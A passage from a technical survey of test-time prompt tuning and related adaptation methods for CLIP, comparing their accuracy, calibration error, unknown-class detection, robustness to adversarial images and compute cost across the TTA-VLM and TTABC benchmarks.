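| High confidence | 60 | 90% | 75% | 0.6 × 15 = 9 points |
| Low confidence | 40 | 55% | 60% | 0.4 × 5 = 2 points |

The ECE is 11%. Overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another do not cancel out.

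A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and assigns 67% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero.

### Why lowering entropy causes overconfidence

Suppose CLIP classifies 100 images with 60% confidence each and gets 60 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A tuning step that lowers entropy then raises its confidence to 75% on every image, because the loss falls as confidence rises, whether or not the answer is correct. If the step also corrects a net three answers, accuracy rises to 63%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) goes from 0 to 12%, the gap between confidence and accuracy.

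Han and Hwang describe the same effect geometrically. TPT moves the text vector that is already closest to the image even closer and pushes the others away. This widens the range of the scores, which the softmax turns into higher confidence.

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TPT improved accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 by about two points, while ECE rose from 2.0% to 10.6%.

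In their benchmark of adaptation methods, Sheng and colleagues found higher calibration error with every method they measured. These are their averages with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

| Method | ECE, ImageNet and its four variants | ECE, ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 6.07% | 5.70% |
| C-TPT | 12.01% | 6.61% |
| TPT | 16.44% | 11.30% |
| MTA | 20.95% | 12.20% |
| RLCF | 28.81% | 20.26% |
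| TPS | 36.50% | 21.16% |

The five adapted versions have similar accuracy on the ImageNet sets, from 46.2% to 47.4%, so the extra confidence of TPS and RLCF comes with almost no gain in accuracy. TPS minimizes the same loss as TPT but moves each class vector independently, which probably lets one step pull the scores much further apart. MTA is overconfident even though it takes no gradient step, perhaps because it gives most weight to views with confident predictions that agree. ZERO is not in the comparison because it counts votes and produces no confidence score.

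Streaming methods have the same problem to very different degrees. On the ImageNet sets, TDA had an ECE of 11.5% and ECALP 53.0%.

### Spreading the text vectors

The usual correction for overconfidence needs labelled images to set its size. In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) looked for a property of the prompt that could replace the labels. They compared 80 hand-written templates and found that templates with similar accuracy could differ widely in calibration. The better calibrated ones placed the classes' text vectors further apart. Among templates close to the best accuracy on each dataset, the correlation between this spread and ECE averaged −0.76 with ViT-B/16.

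C-TPT therefore adds a reward for spread to TPT's loss. If $\bar t$ is the average of the K text vectors, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\lVert t_c - \bar t\,\rVert_2$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the reward. (Han and Hwang print this term with a plus sign, which would draw the vectors together.)

Vectors can be far from their common center and still lie close to each other. O-TPT, which Sharifdeen and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore compares the classes in pairs and pushes every pair toward a right angle. With the normalized text vectors as the rows of a matrix T and I as the identity matrix, the loss is

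$$L_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\,\lVert TT^{\top} - I\rVert_2^2$$

Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, object that right angles between all classes are impossible when there are more classes than dimensions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the vectors of ViT-B/16 have 512 dimensions. A-TPT instead enlarges the smallest angle between any two classes. In essence, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda\,\min_{i\neq j}\,\arccos(t_i\cdot t_j)$$

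Four vectors of length one in a plane show how the three terms differ:

| Arrangement | C-TPT: average distance from center | O-TPT: penalty | A-TPT: smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, pointing in opposite directions | 1 | 12 | 0° |
| Four vectors evenly spaced | 1 | 4 | 90° |

C-TPT's term has the same value for both arrangements, although the first makes two pairs of classes indistinguishable. O-TPT's penalty is lower for the second arrangement but not zero, because it squares the similarities and so penalizes opposite vectors as much as identical ones. Ahamed and colleagues also argue that O-TPT uses the space poorly when there are few classes. With ten classes, that loss must be small in theory, since ten vectors can all be at most about 96° apart, compared with 90° when they are orthogonal.

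*SoC* (2026) adds another term of this kind, which takes class meanings into account when separating the classes. Liang and colleagues ran all four methods with ViT-B/16. Their group of eleven datasets consists of ImageNet and the ten datasets outside the ImageNet family.

| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets | ECE, eleven datasets | Accuracy, four ImageNet variants | ECE, four ImageNet variants |
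|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |
| C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23% | 59.25% | 6.67% |
| O-TPT | 64.05% | 4.77% | 57.51% | 4.97% |
| A-TPT | 64.12% | 4.33% | 58.20% | 4.34% |
| SoC | 63.95% | 4.31% | 58.12% | 4.87% |

All four bring the ECE down to roughly the level of zero-shot CLIP but lose accuracy. C-TPT keeps about half of TPT's gain on the eleven datasets and somewhat more on the variants. O-TPT loses about nine tenths of the gain on both, and SoC loses all of it on the eleven datasets. Someone who can accept the lower accuracy could use CLIP without tuning and get similar calibration with much less computation.

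The optimizer may explain this loss of accuracy. TPT's single AdamW step has a nearly fixed length, so an added term changes the step's direction but barely changes its size. The added terms depend only on the text vectors, so they are the same for every image. If λ is large enough for such a term to dominate, the prompt moves in nearly the same way for every image.

It is also unclear whether spread itself improves calibration. In a Caltech101 example from Ahamed and colleagues, A-TPT started from the template "a [class]" and lowered ECE from 5.66% to 2.23%, but their measure of the angle between classes rose only from 0.643 to 0.649. Judging by the untuned templates in the same example, a rise that small should have made almost no difference to ECE.

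### Evening out the dimensions

Han and Hwang likewise observed good calibration without much spread and looked for another cause. They found that a single dimension has by far the largest value in the text vectors of all classes, and that a different one dominates the image vectors. Their method, D-TPT, reduces the dominance within each text vector. It applies a softmax to the vector's entries and compares the result with the uniform distribution U:

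$$L_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(t_c)\,\|\,U\big)$$

Lowering this term raises the entropy over the dimensions of the text vector, while TPT's own loss lowers the entropy over the classes.

With ViT-B/16, D-TPT had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.2% on the eleven datasets, compared with 11.4% for TPT, but its accuracy was 0.4 points lower. With ResNet-50, its accuracy was 0.9 points lower, and its ECE of 5.9% was slightly higher than O-TPT's 5.6%.

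Han and Hwang also measured whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the predictions by confidence, calculated the error rate among those above each cut-off, and averaged these rates. With ViT-B/16, the average was 18.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 18.6% for TPT, even though TPT makes fewer errors overall. C-TPT and O-TPT did slightly worse than TPT, at 18.8% and 18.7%, and D-TPT did best, at 18.2%. The differences are small, but they show that a much lower ECE does not necessarily help an operator identify doubtful images.

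Two further papers change other parts of the procedure. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) searches in advance, without data, for a starting prompt at which small changes barely affect the loss. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* reports better calibration than earlier methods, with an average accuracy of 63.99% on the ten datasets, close to zero-shot CLIP's 63.6%.

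### Rescaling the temperature

Liang and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by leaving TPT's tuning unchanged. They first kept TPT's predictions but reported zero-shot CLIP's confidence instead of TPT's. This reduced ECE more than C-TPT did, which suggests that most of the calibration error comes from inflated confidence.

The swap combines an answer and a confidence that may refer to different classes. Their full method, CoTS, instead divides all of TPT's scores by one number τ, chosen separately for each image. Let $\hat p_i(\tau)$ be TPT's rescaled prediction for view i, and $p_i$ the prediction of zero-shot CLIP. CoTS chooses

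$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\Big(\max_c \hat p_{ic}(\tau) - \max_c p_{ic}\Big)^2$$

where Ω contains the six augmented views with the most confident predictions after tuning. In a problem with two classes, if TPT states 80% where zero-shot CLIP states 60%, τ is about 3.4. As with any change of temperature, the answer stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

CoTS lowered TPT's ECE from 11.3% to 4.3% on the eleven datasets and from 11.9% to 5.3% on the ImageNet variants. It also works on methods that are more overconfident than TPT, lowering ECE on the variants from 27.2% to 6.7% for TPS and from 34.3% to 9.4% for TTL.

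A second version averages the rescaled predictions for the original image and the confident views. On the ImageNet variants, it raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.0% and had an ECE of 5.4%. On the eleven datasets, accuracy stayed at 65.2%.

The method relies on zero-shot CLIP being well calibrated. CLIP is less well calibrated on Caltech101, where its ECE is 5.9%. TPT happens to lower this to 4.4%, and CoTS raises it back up to 6.1%. The method would also fail on any images where CLIP's confidence is badly wrong, and an operator without labels could not easily notice the failure.

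### Images from classes not on the list

CLIP chooses one of the class names it receives, even if none fits the image. An operator can try to detect images that fit none of the names by CLIP's low confidence in its choice. To test this, Sheng and colleagues removed half of the class names from each of the ten datasets and treated images of the removed classes as unknown. They measured the result with AUC, the chance that a random image from a listed class gets higher confidence than a random unknown one, which would be 50% for guessing.

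| Method, ResNet-50 | Average AUC | Change from zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.2% | |
| C-TPT | 65.6% | −0.6 |
| TPS | 65.1% | −1.1 |
| TPT | 64.6% | −1.6 |
| ZERO | 63.6% | −2.6 |
| MTA | 63.5% | −2.7 |
| RLCF | 62.1% | −4.1 |

When an image belongs to none of the listed classes, lowering entropy shifts the prediction toward the listed class that already scores highest, which removes some of the uncertainty that would have shown the image's class was unknown.

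The AUC depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so it can behave differently from ECE. TPS has the highest calibration error of these methods but loses only about a point of AUC, which means it inflates the confidence of known and unknown images by similar amounts.

Adaptation is a minor part of the problem, since zero-shot CLIP is already poor at detecting unknown classes. On aircraft its AUC is 31%, so it tends to be more confident about aircraft models missing from its list of classes than about those on it.

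### Images altered to cause errors

Adversarial images are altered to make the model misclassify them, and they can also corrupt a streaming method's memory. CLIP is an easy target because its weights are public. In the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, the attack on ViT-B/16 changes each color value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives average accuracy on the attacked images. Its last column leaves out aircraft, for a reason explained below.

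| Method | Source of the final answer | Ten datasets | Nine datasets, without aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | original image | 1.82% | 0.02% |
| TPT | original image | 1.92% | 0.03% |
| TPS | original image | 1.99% | 0.02% |
| MTA | weighted views | 26.05% | 26.7% |
| R-TPT | weighted views | 37.57% | 39.6% |
| ZERO | vote of confident views | 37.68% | 39.6% |

TPT in effect offers no protection against the attack. Nearly all of its 1.92% accuracy under attack comes from the aircraft dataset, where unadapted CLIP also scores 18%. The attack apparently failed to work properly on that dataset, since other researchers later tested the same version of CLIP under attack and found an accuracy of zero.

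The attack tailors its changes to the exact pixels of one image. Cropping, rotating or recoloring the image disturbs these changes, so CLIP often classifies the altered copies correctly. TPT uses the copies to tune the prompt but then classifies the original. The attack has moved the original's image vector far from the right class, and a slightly different prompt cannot correct for that. In ZERO's vote, the attacked original has at most one vote in six.

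### R-TPT: entropy per view and weighted views

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, adapted prompt tuning to attacked images. Marginal entropy, as shown for MEMO, is the sum of the average entropy of the views and a term for their disagreement. R-TPT drops the disagreement term and minimizes only

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} H(p_i)$$

where S again contains the confident views. The reason is that an attacked original often gives a wrong answer with great confidence, passes the confidence filter and distorts the average.

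Suppose the attacked picture shows a dog. CLIP assigns the original a 99% probability of being a cat, and assigns each of two crops 60% dog and 40% cat, so the average is 60% cat. Minimizing marginal entropy lowers the dog score on each crop by 0.03, in the units used for TPT's worked example. Minimizing the entropy of each view separately raises it by 0.03, because the prediction for each crop becomes more confident.

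R-TPT then averages the predictions of all the views, with weights that depend on their reliability:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

$N_i$ is the set of k views whose image vectors are closest to that of view i. A softmax turns these values into weights. Failed crops and attacked originals tend to lie far from the other views, so they get little weight. The weight of an attacked original is close to zero.

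An ablation with ResNet-50 on eight datasets shows what each part contributes:

| Version | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Entropy step only | 55.2% | 3.6% |
| Plain average of the views | 50.6% | 41.3% |
| Plain average and entropy step | 53.3% | 44.3% |
| Weighted average | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| Weighted average and entropy step (R-TPT) | 53.7% | 45.8% |

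Plain averaging accounts for about 90% of the gain in robustness. It lowers accuracy on clean images, but the entropy step restores it. With ViT-B/16, however, R-TPT's accuracy on clean images was 61.1%, compared with 61.4% for zero-shot CLIP, and on satellite images it fell from 42.2% to 34.7%. ZERO, which tunes nothing, matches R-TPT under attack, so this kind of protection does not require prompt tuning.

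### SS-TPT: judging the views

Kim and Um (2026), in *SS-TPT*, give each view two scores. Stability measures how little the prediction changes when the method slightly alters the view again, and suitability measures how close the view's image vector is to those of the other views. After rescaling both to the range from 0 to 1, SS-TPT combines them and turns the result into weights:

$$Z_i = 0.6\,\text{stability}_i + 0.4\,\text{suitability}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/0.25}}$$

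A view with the best possible scores gets about 55 times the weight of one with the worst.

SS-TPT restores a disagreement term, but it compares each view with the weighted average of the others, so an attacked view has little influence on the target. The final answer is also a weighted average. When Kim and Um instead used the most confident view as the target, robustness was lower than with any other option they tried, because an attack can make a wrong prediction very confident. Any method that selects views by entropy has the same weakness.

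With ResNet-50 and 15 augmented views, SS-TPT averaged 46.8% accuracy on attacked images from the ten datasets, compared with 40.4% for R-TPT with the same number of views. With ViT-B/16, the gap was smaller, at 41.1% to 39.1%. On clean images, SS-TPT was about one percentage point below zero-shot CLIP with either encoder. Kim and Um acknowledge that SS-TPT would fail if several corrupted views resembled one another and gave stable predictions.

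### Attackers who know the defence

For all these results, the researchers computed the attack images against plain CLIP and then showed them to the adapted system. Sheng and colleagues defend this as realistic in the *R-TPT* paper because attackers have the public model but don't know which defence an operator has added. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) makes the same assumption. This method weakens all the results because the defences are also public, and an attacker may guess that one of them is in use.

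An attack aimed at one model's weights can be a lenient test of another model. With ResNet-50, TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained on attacked images, averaged 37.1% accuracy on clean images and 37.0% on attacked ones, evidently because the attack targeted weights other than its own. In a separate test with ViT-B/32 and larger changes to the images, TeCoA's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 11.6%.

Attackers can do more damage, even without knowing the defence, by designing the attack to survive alterations of the image. Kim and Um (2026) tested such an attack in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*. On ViT-B/32, R-TPT's average accuracy was 20.8% under this attack, compared with 37.5% under the standard one. This supports the explanation that using multiple views of an image helps by disrupting the attacker's fragile changes to it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing defences degrade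 sharply as attacks get stronger.

A few experiments aim the attack at the defended system itself, and there the protection shrinks:

| Defence | Test | Standard attack | Attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-TPT, ResNet-50 | Caltech101 | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| SS-TPT, ResNet-50 | textures | 34.6% | 22.1% |
| MAC, ViT-B/32 | average of ten datasets | 45.2% | 17.5% |

In the second paper, Kim and Um propose MAC, which adds small changes to two views to undo the attack, then averages their predictions. It does not tune a prompt. MAC beats R-TPT by almost eight points under the standard attack, but loses more than half of its accuracy when the attacker takes MAC into account.

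SS-TPT resists attack better, but its test was milder. The attack made smaller changes and used only seven steps of computation, compared with 100 in the standard attack on MAC. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects the image vectors directly, also reports some remaining robustness against informed attackers.

R-TPT appears in both comparisons and scores 36.2% on the images built to defeat MAC, more than MAC itself. Those images were not designed to defeat R-TPT, so the higher score does not show that it is the safer defence. Neither experiment designed an attack against R-TPT or ZERO, so their accuracy of about 37% applies only to attackers who do not take the defence into account.

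## 2025–2026: Accuracy and cost compared under one protocol

Most papers on adapting CLIP copy the accuracies of competing methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. A gain from a different template or a different way of making views can then be mistaken for a gain from a better method. Two groups have each rerun many methods in a single codebase. Sheng and colleagues did so in 2025 with the benchmark TTA-VLM, which also produced their calibration and attack results, and Huang and colleagues did so in 2026 with TTABC.

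### TTA-VLM

TTA-VLM compares eight single-instance and seven streaming methods on ImageNet, its four variants and the ten other datasets. All methods start from the same model files and use the template "a photo of a [class]". Single-instance methods get 64 views of each image, one a lightly altered copy and 63 made with AugMix. Streaming methods receive one image at a time in a fixed order. Sheng and colleagues kept the settings recommended in each method's original code and left out methods that need a language model, an image generator or ImageNet statistics.

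| Method | Setting | Ten other datasets, ResNet-50 | Four ImageNet variants, ResNet-50 | Ten other datasets, ViT-B/16 | Four ImageNet variants, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | none | 55.84% | 40.70% | 63.71% | 57.20% |
| TPT | single-instance | 57.80% | 43.83% | 64.85% | 60.80% |
| MTA | single-instance | 56.82% | 43.89% | 64.86% | 61.53% |
| ZERO | single-instance | 55.76% | 44.24% | 63.92% | 62.48% |
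| TPS | single-instance | 56.86% | 43.80% | 64.64% | 61.77% |
| TDA | streaming | 58.10% | 42.24% | 66.29% | 58.62% |
| BoostAdapter | streaming | 58.60% | 44.86% | 66.87% | 62.04% |
| ECALP | streaming | 59.38% | 42.45% | 67.95% | 58.86% |

With ResNet-50, TPT is the best single-instance method on the ten other datasets. The paper's text gives TPT's average as 55.7%, but the ten results in the table average 57.80%. On the ImageNet variants, ZERO beats TPT by only 0.4 points. Sheng and colleagues conclude that later methods have added little to TPT.

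That conclusion fits ResNet-50 better than the transformers. ZERO's lead over TPT on the variants grows to 1.7 points with ViT-B/16 and to 2.9 with ViT-B/32, a transformer that splits the image into larger patches. With ViT-B/32, TPT gains 2.7 points over zero-shot CLIP, slightly less than ZERO gains over TPT.

Streaming methods get the best results on the ten other datasets. With ResNet-50, however, three of the seven (DPE, OnZeta and DynaPrompt) score below TPT, so Sheng and colleagues' claim that streaming methods consistently do better there is too strong. EuroSAT also has a large influence on the averages. With ViT-B/16, leaving it out cuts TDA's lead over TPT from 1.4 points to half a point. ECALP's lead holds up better, falling from 3.1 points to 2.0.

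On the ImageNet variants, using several views of an image affects accuracy more than using a memory. DMN can run with or without augmented views. With ResNet-50, it scores 21.9% on ImageNet-A from a single view, about the same as zero-shot CLIP, and 30.6% with augmented views. On the ten other datasets, the two versions differ by 0.1 points. BoostAdapter, DPE and DynaPrompt also use augmented views, while TDA, OnZeta and ECALP do not. Differences between single-instance and streaming methods on the ImageNet variants therefore partly reflect whether the methods use augmented views.

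### Models other than plain CLIP

Sheng and colleagues also started from SigLIP, CoOp, MaPLe and TeCoA. SigLIP has two encoders like CLIP, but its training loss scores each image-text pair separately. CoOp and MaPLe use prompts learned from labelled ImageNet images, and TeCoA is the version of CLIP trained on attacked images.

| Starting model | Test sets | No adaptation | TPT | ZERO | ECALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
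| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | four ImageNet variants | 67.34% | 68.23% | 72.44% | not tested |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | ten other datasets | 73.89% | 74.12% | 71.41% | not tested |
| CoOp, ResNet-50 | ten other datasets | 56.20% | 57.12% | 56.02% | 58.48% |
| MaPLe, ViT-B/16 | ten other datasets | 64.63% | 65.29% | 64.35% | 67.79% |
| TeCoA, ResNet-50 | ten other datasets | 36.23% | 35.96% | 34.53% | 41.19% |

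ZERO raises SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.1% to 61.8%. Its drop in accuracy on the ten other datasets comes almost entirely from satellite images (41.3% to 24.5%) and aircraft (40.7% to 34.1%). With CLIP's ViT-B/16, ZERO slightly improves accuracy on aircraft, so a method's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. RLCF lowers SigLIP's accuracy by more than four points on both groups of test sets, probably because its reward comes from a CLIP model, which is a weaker classifier than SigLIP.

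TPT gains 0.9 points when it starts from CoOp's prompt, compared with 2.0 from the fixed template, and its final accuracy is lower. Sheng and colleagues suggest that CoOp has already corrected the boundaries between classes and leaves little to improve. This is doubtful, because CoOp's prompt was learned on ImageNet and improves on the plain template by only 0.4 points here. They also tested the tuned models only on the ten other datasets. Shu and colleagues found that on the ImageNet variants, TPT added 3.5 points to CoOp with ViT-B/16, about as much as it added to plain CLIP. TPT and CoOp may therefore combine poorly only on classes that the labelled training didn't cover.

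With TeCoA, every single-instance method lowers accuracy except C-TPT, which adds 0.3 points, whereas the streaming methods TDA and ECALP add 3.7 and 5.0. Sheng and colleagues leave the cause open. Streaming does not always help, since DPE halves TeCoA's average accuracy to 18.2% and gets 2.8% on pets. The TeCoA results for DMN and OnZeta are identical on all ten datasets, so at least one row is presumably a copying error.

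### TTABC

TTABC covers more than 20 methods and adds ImageNet-C at its highest severity. Huang and colleagues used one codebase, one random seed and one type of graphics card, with ViT-B/16 as the main model. By default, they used the plain template, 64 views and, for methods that tune parameters, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They departed from these defaults where a method's original implementation differs, and some of these exceptions affect the ranking.

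| Method | Setting | Four ImageNet variants | Ten other datasets | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | none | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| TPT | single-instance | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
| TPS | single-instance | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| MTA | single-instance | 60.77% | 64.86% | 25.42% |
| ZERO | single-instance | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |
| TDA | streaming | 58.50% | 66.49% | 27.86% |
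| DoTA | streaming | 62.53% | 65.90% | 25.81% |
| ECALP | streaming | 60.21% | 68.03% | 29.76% |
| OnZeta | streaming | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| SAR | streaming, normalization layers | 57.47% | 63.93% | 31.62% |
| DeYO | streaming, normalization layers | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |

(The averages in the paper's text are higher for the natural shifts, such as 64.46% for TPS, because they include ImageNet itself.)

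A different method leads on each group of test sets. Huang and colleagues say TPS leads on the ImageNet variants because these sets keep ImageNet's classes and change only how the pictures look. CLIP's text vectors for those classes are already good, so a small adjustment or a combination of views is enough.

The ranking of the methods changes from one ImageNet variant to another, which the average does not show. On ImageNet-A, TPS scores 58.4% and OnZeta 48.6%, but on ImageNet-Sketch, OnZeta scores 52.1%, ECALP 51.7% and TPS 50.3%. In TTA-VLM, ECALP leads on sketches but does slightly worse than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-A. A likely reason is that sketches share a style, so earlier ones help classify later ones, whereas the photographs in ImageNet-A have little in common except that they are hard to classify.

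The ten other datasets often have specialized classes that CLIP represents poorly. Huang and colleagues argue that a stream of images can supply the missing information, while altered copies of one image cannot. But specialized classes favor streaming only if CLIP already recognizes them well enough. On human actions, OnZeta raises accuracy from 65.1% to 75.6%. On aircraft, TDA scores 23.6%, no better than zero-shot CLIP, and ECALP only 26.0%. CLIP misclassifies more than three quarters of the aircraft, so most of the labels a streaming method learns from are wrong.

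On corrupted images, the leading methods adjust normalization layers, as Tent does. This can compensate for the changes that noise and blur make to an image's low-level statistics. All such methods in the comparison learn from batches of 64 images and keep their changes over the stream. Tent reaches only 26.9% accuracy. SAR improves on it by ignoring high-entropy predictions and limiting the influence of noisy gradients. DeYO also tests whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, rearranges them, and learns from the image only if the predicted class becomes much less probable.

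TPT scores about four points below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise and about one point above it on the other twelve corruptions, so their averages are almost the same. ZERO does worse, lowering accuracy on Gaussian noise from 13.3% to 3.8%. AugMix probably distorts noisy images so much that even the model's confident predictions on the augmented views are unreliable.

The result for normalization layers may not hold for ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues did not report SAR or DeYO with that encoder, but they tested BATCLIP, which tunes the normalization layers of both encoders. BATCLIP reaches 30.9% on ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16. With ResNet-50, it lowers accuracy from 11.3% to 3.2% on ImageNet-C and from 40.7% to 19.9% on the ImageNet variants.

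### Why the two benchmarks disagree

TPS leads on the ImageNet variants in TTABC but trails ZERO in TTA-VLM. The main difference is that TPS uses the plain template in TTA-VLM, but CLIP's templates together with GPT-4 descriptions in TTABC. In the ablation by Sui and colleagues, that richer text added 2.6 points to TPS's average. TPS leads TPT by 3.1 points in TTABC, so most of that lead probably comes from the text. Without the richer text, TPS would score about 60.4%, slightly less than ZERO and MTA.

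Results on individual datasets support this explanation. On textures, TPS scores 54.3% in TTABC and 46.0% with the plain template in TTA-VLM. On pets, it scores 80.7% in TTABC and 87.4% in TTA-VLM. The richer text seems to help with textures and hurt with cat and dog breeds.

OnZeta also benefits from its settings in TTABC, which runs it with seven templates and averages its predictions over five random orders of the stream. If TTABC averages the predictions themselves, the answer for an image can depend on images that arrive after it. In TTA-VLM, with one template and one order, OnZeta scores 65.8% on the ten other datasets, slightly less than TDA, compared with 69.4% in TTABC. ECALP provides better evidence for streaming on these datasets because it averages about 68.0% in both benchmarks.

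Even TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A varies:

| Source | TPT on ImageNet-A | Known difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 54.8% | random crops, AdamW |
| TTA-VLM | 54.8% | AugMix views |
| TTABC | 52.1% | AugMix views, SGD |
| Zanella and Ben Ayed | 51.2% | 1,000 of the 7,500 images |

The figure from Zanella and Ben Ayed is about 3.5 points below the original result. A sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points either way, so sampling could explain much of that gap but probably not all of it. For TTABC, the augmented views explain part of the gap, since TPT gained 1.7 points when Huang and colleagues replaced AugMix with random crops. The optimizer may explain the rest, because an SGD step shrinks when the gradient is small, while TPT's usual AdamW step hardly does. But TTA-VLM also uses AugMix and matches the original result, so knowing only that a benchmark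 uses AugMix isn't enough to explain a lower result.

Other gaps are larger. ZERO scores 59.8% on ImageNet-A in TTA-VLM and 56.1% in TTABC, where it keeps 30% of the views instead of 10%. BoostAdapter scores 58.2% in TTA-VLM and 49.0% in TTABC. RLCF averages 58.1% on the variants in TTABC, ten points below the result in its paper, although both evaluations use ViT-L/14 as the reward model. Huang and colleagues do not explain this gap, and RLCF's low rank in TTABC may reflect the reimplementation more than the method.

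The order of the stream mattered less than these settings. Huang and colleagues sorted the test images by the entropy of CLIP's predictions and ran four streaming methods on them in both orders. TDA scored 49.5% on ImageNet-A with the easy images first and 48.1% with the hard ones first. ECALP changed the most, dropping from 87.3% to 85.7% on Food101.

### Time and memory

In TTABC, TPT takes 0.35 seconds per image and TPS takes 0.21, while most methods that compute no gradients take between 0.10 and 0.15. DiffTPT takes 21 seconds because it generates new pictures, so it would need nearly 44 hours for the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A. These figures are approximate. A table in the same paper gives TPT's total time on ImageNet-A as 1,546 seconds, which is 0.21 seconds per image rather than 0.35.

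| Method | Memory, TTABC | Memory, TTA-VLM | Time per image, TTA-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.75 GiB | 1.4 GB | 0.07 s |
| TPT | 3.80 GiB | 14.7 GB | 0.44 s |
| TPS | 0.94 GiB | 1.5 GB | 0.06 s |
| MTA | 1.65 GiB | 1.5 GB | 0.12 s |
| ZERO | 1.78 GiB | 1.6 GB | 0.38 s |
| TDA | 1.34 GiB | 1.4 GB | 0.07 s |
| OnZeta | 1.31 GiB | 31.1 GB | 0.07 s |

TTA-VLM reports far higher memory use for TPT than TTABC does. TTA-VLM measured it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and TTABC's lower figure would make sense if it was measured on ImageNet-A, which has only 200. Sui and colleagues found that TPT's running time grows linearly with the number of classes, while TPS stays at about 65 milliseconds.

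Some of the differences in time and memory reflect the code more than the method. ZERO classifies the same number of views as MTA and then only counts votes, yet it takes three times as long in TTA-VLM. Farina and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds for ZERO. OnZeta's memory use differs by a factor of more than 20 between the two benchmarks. It is safer to conclude that prompt tuning requires a lot of compute, since results from both benchmarks and the earlier papers support this.

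Tuning only when it is likely to help saves computation. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's answers before and after TPT's step. On ImageNet and EuroSAT, fewer than 10% of the steps corrected a wrong answer. The rest didn't change whether the answer was right, or turned a right answer into a wrong one. Their method, Cross-Augmentation Similarity (CAS), compares the prediction for the original image with those for the confident views. If they largely agree, CAS skips the step and returns CLIP's own answer. It skipped nearly 85% of the steps without lowering overall accuracy.

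The time saved is less than 85%, because CAS still has to encode and classify the views. If that takes about as long as MTA does in TTA-VLM, skipping 85% of the steps would cut TPT's time from 0.44 to roughly 0.17 seconds per image. Peak memory would not fall, because the remaining steps still need it. Jiang and colleagues also applied CAS to ZERO, but it can save almost nothing there because the vote is the only work left to skip.

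### Choosing a setting for the data

Single-instance methods suit images that have little in common, as in ImageNet-A. For such images, combining confident views is the strongest option that needs no outside information, and it works well with better text. In *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024) averaged the image vectors of the confident views and compared the result with text vectors averaged over many templates. Without a gradient step, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 62.7%, compared with 54.3% for TPT in their own run.

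The evidence favors streaming for a long series of images from one specialized field or in one style, provided that CLIP already classifies a fair share of them correctly. Better text prompts are worth trying first, since an operator usually knows what kind of images to expect. When Döbler and colleagues changed the template for EuroSAT to "a blurry satellite photo of [class]", accuracy rose from 41.5% to 53.7%. TDA reaches 54.1% in TTABC with the plain template, so the more specific template achieved nearly as much as a memory of earlier images. Hand-written templates combined with language-model descriptions, without adaptation, beat TPT on four of Döbler and colleagues' seven ImageNet test sets and require encoding only one image instead of 64.

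Methods that adjust the normalization layers over the stream are the best choice with ViT-B/16 when all the images have the same noise or blur. They gain less than a point over zero-shot CLIP on undamaged images, so an operator has to be fairly sure that the damage is shared.

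## 2026: Which step of the procedure produces the gain

Since ZERO's vote is often as accurate as TPT's tuned prompt, it is unclear what the gradient step contributes. In 2026, two studies changed one stage of the procedure at a time, and a third examined which images need the gradient step.

### Views, filter and steps

Huang and colleagues varied the settings of TPT and TPS on ImageNet-A with ViT-B/16:

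| Change | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| More views, with one step | +3.8 points | +7.5 points |
| The most confident 10% of views instead of all | +3.0 points | +7.7 points |
| 20 steps instead of one | +4.1 points | +0.7 points |

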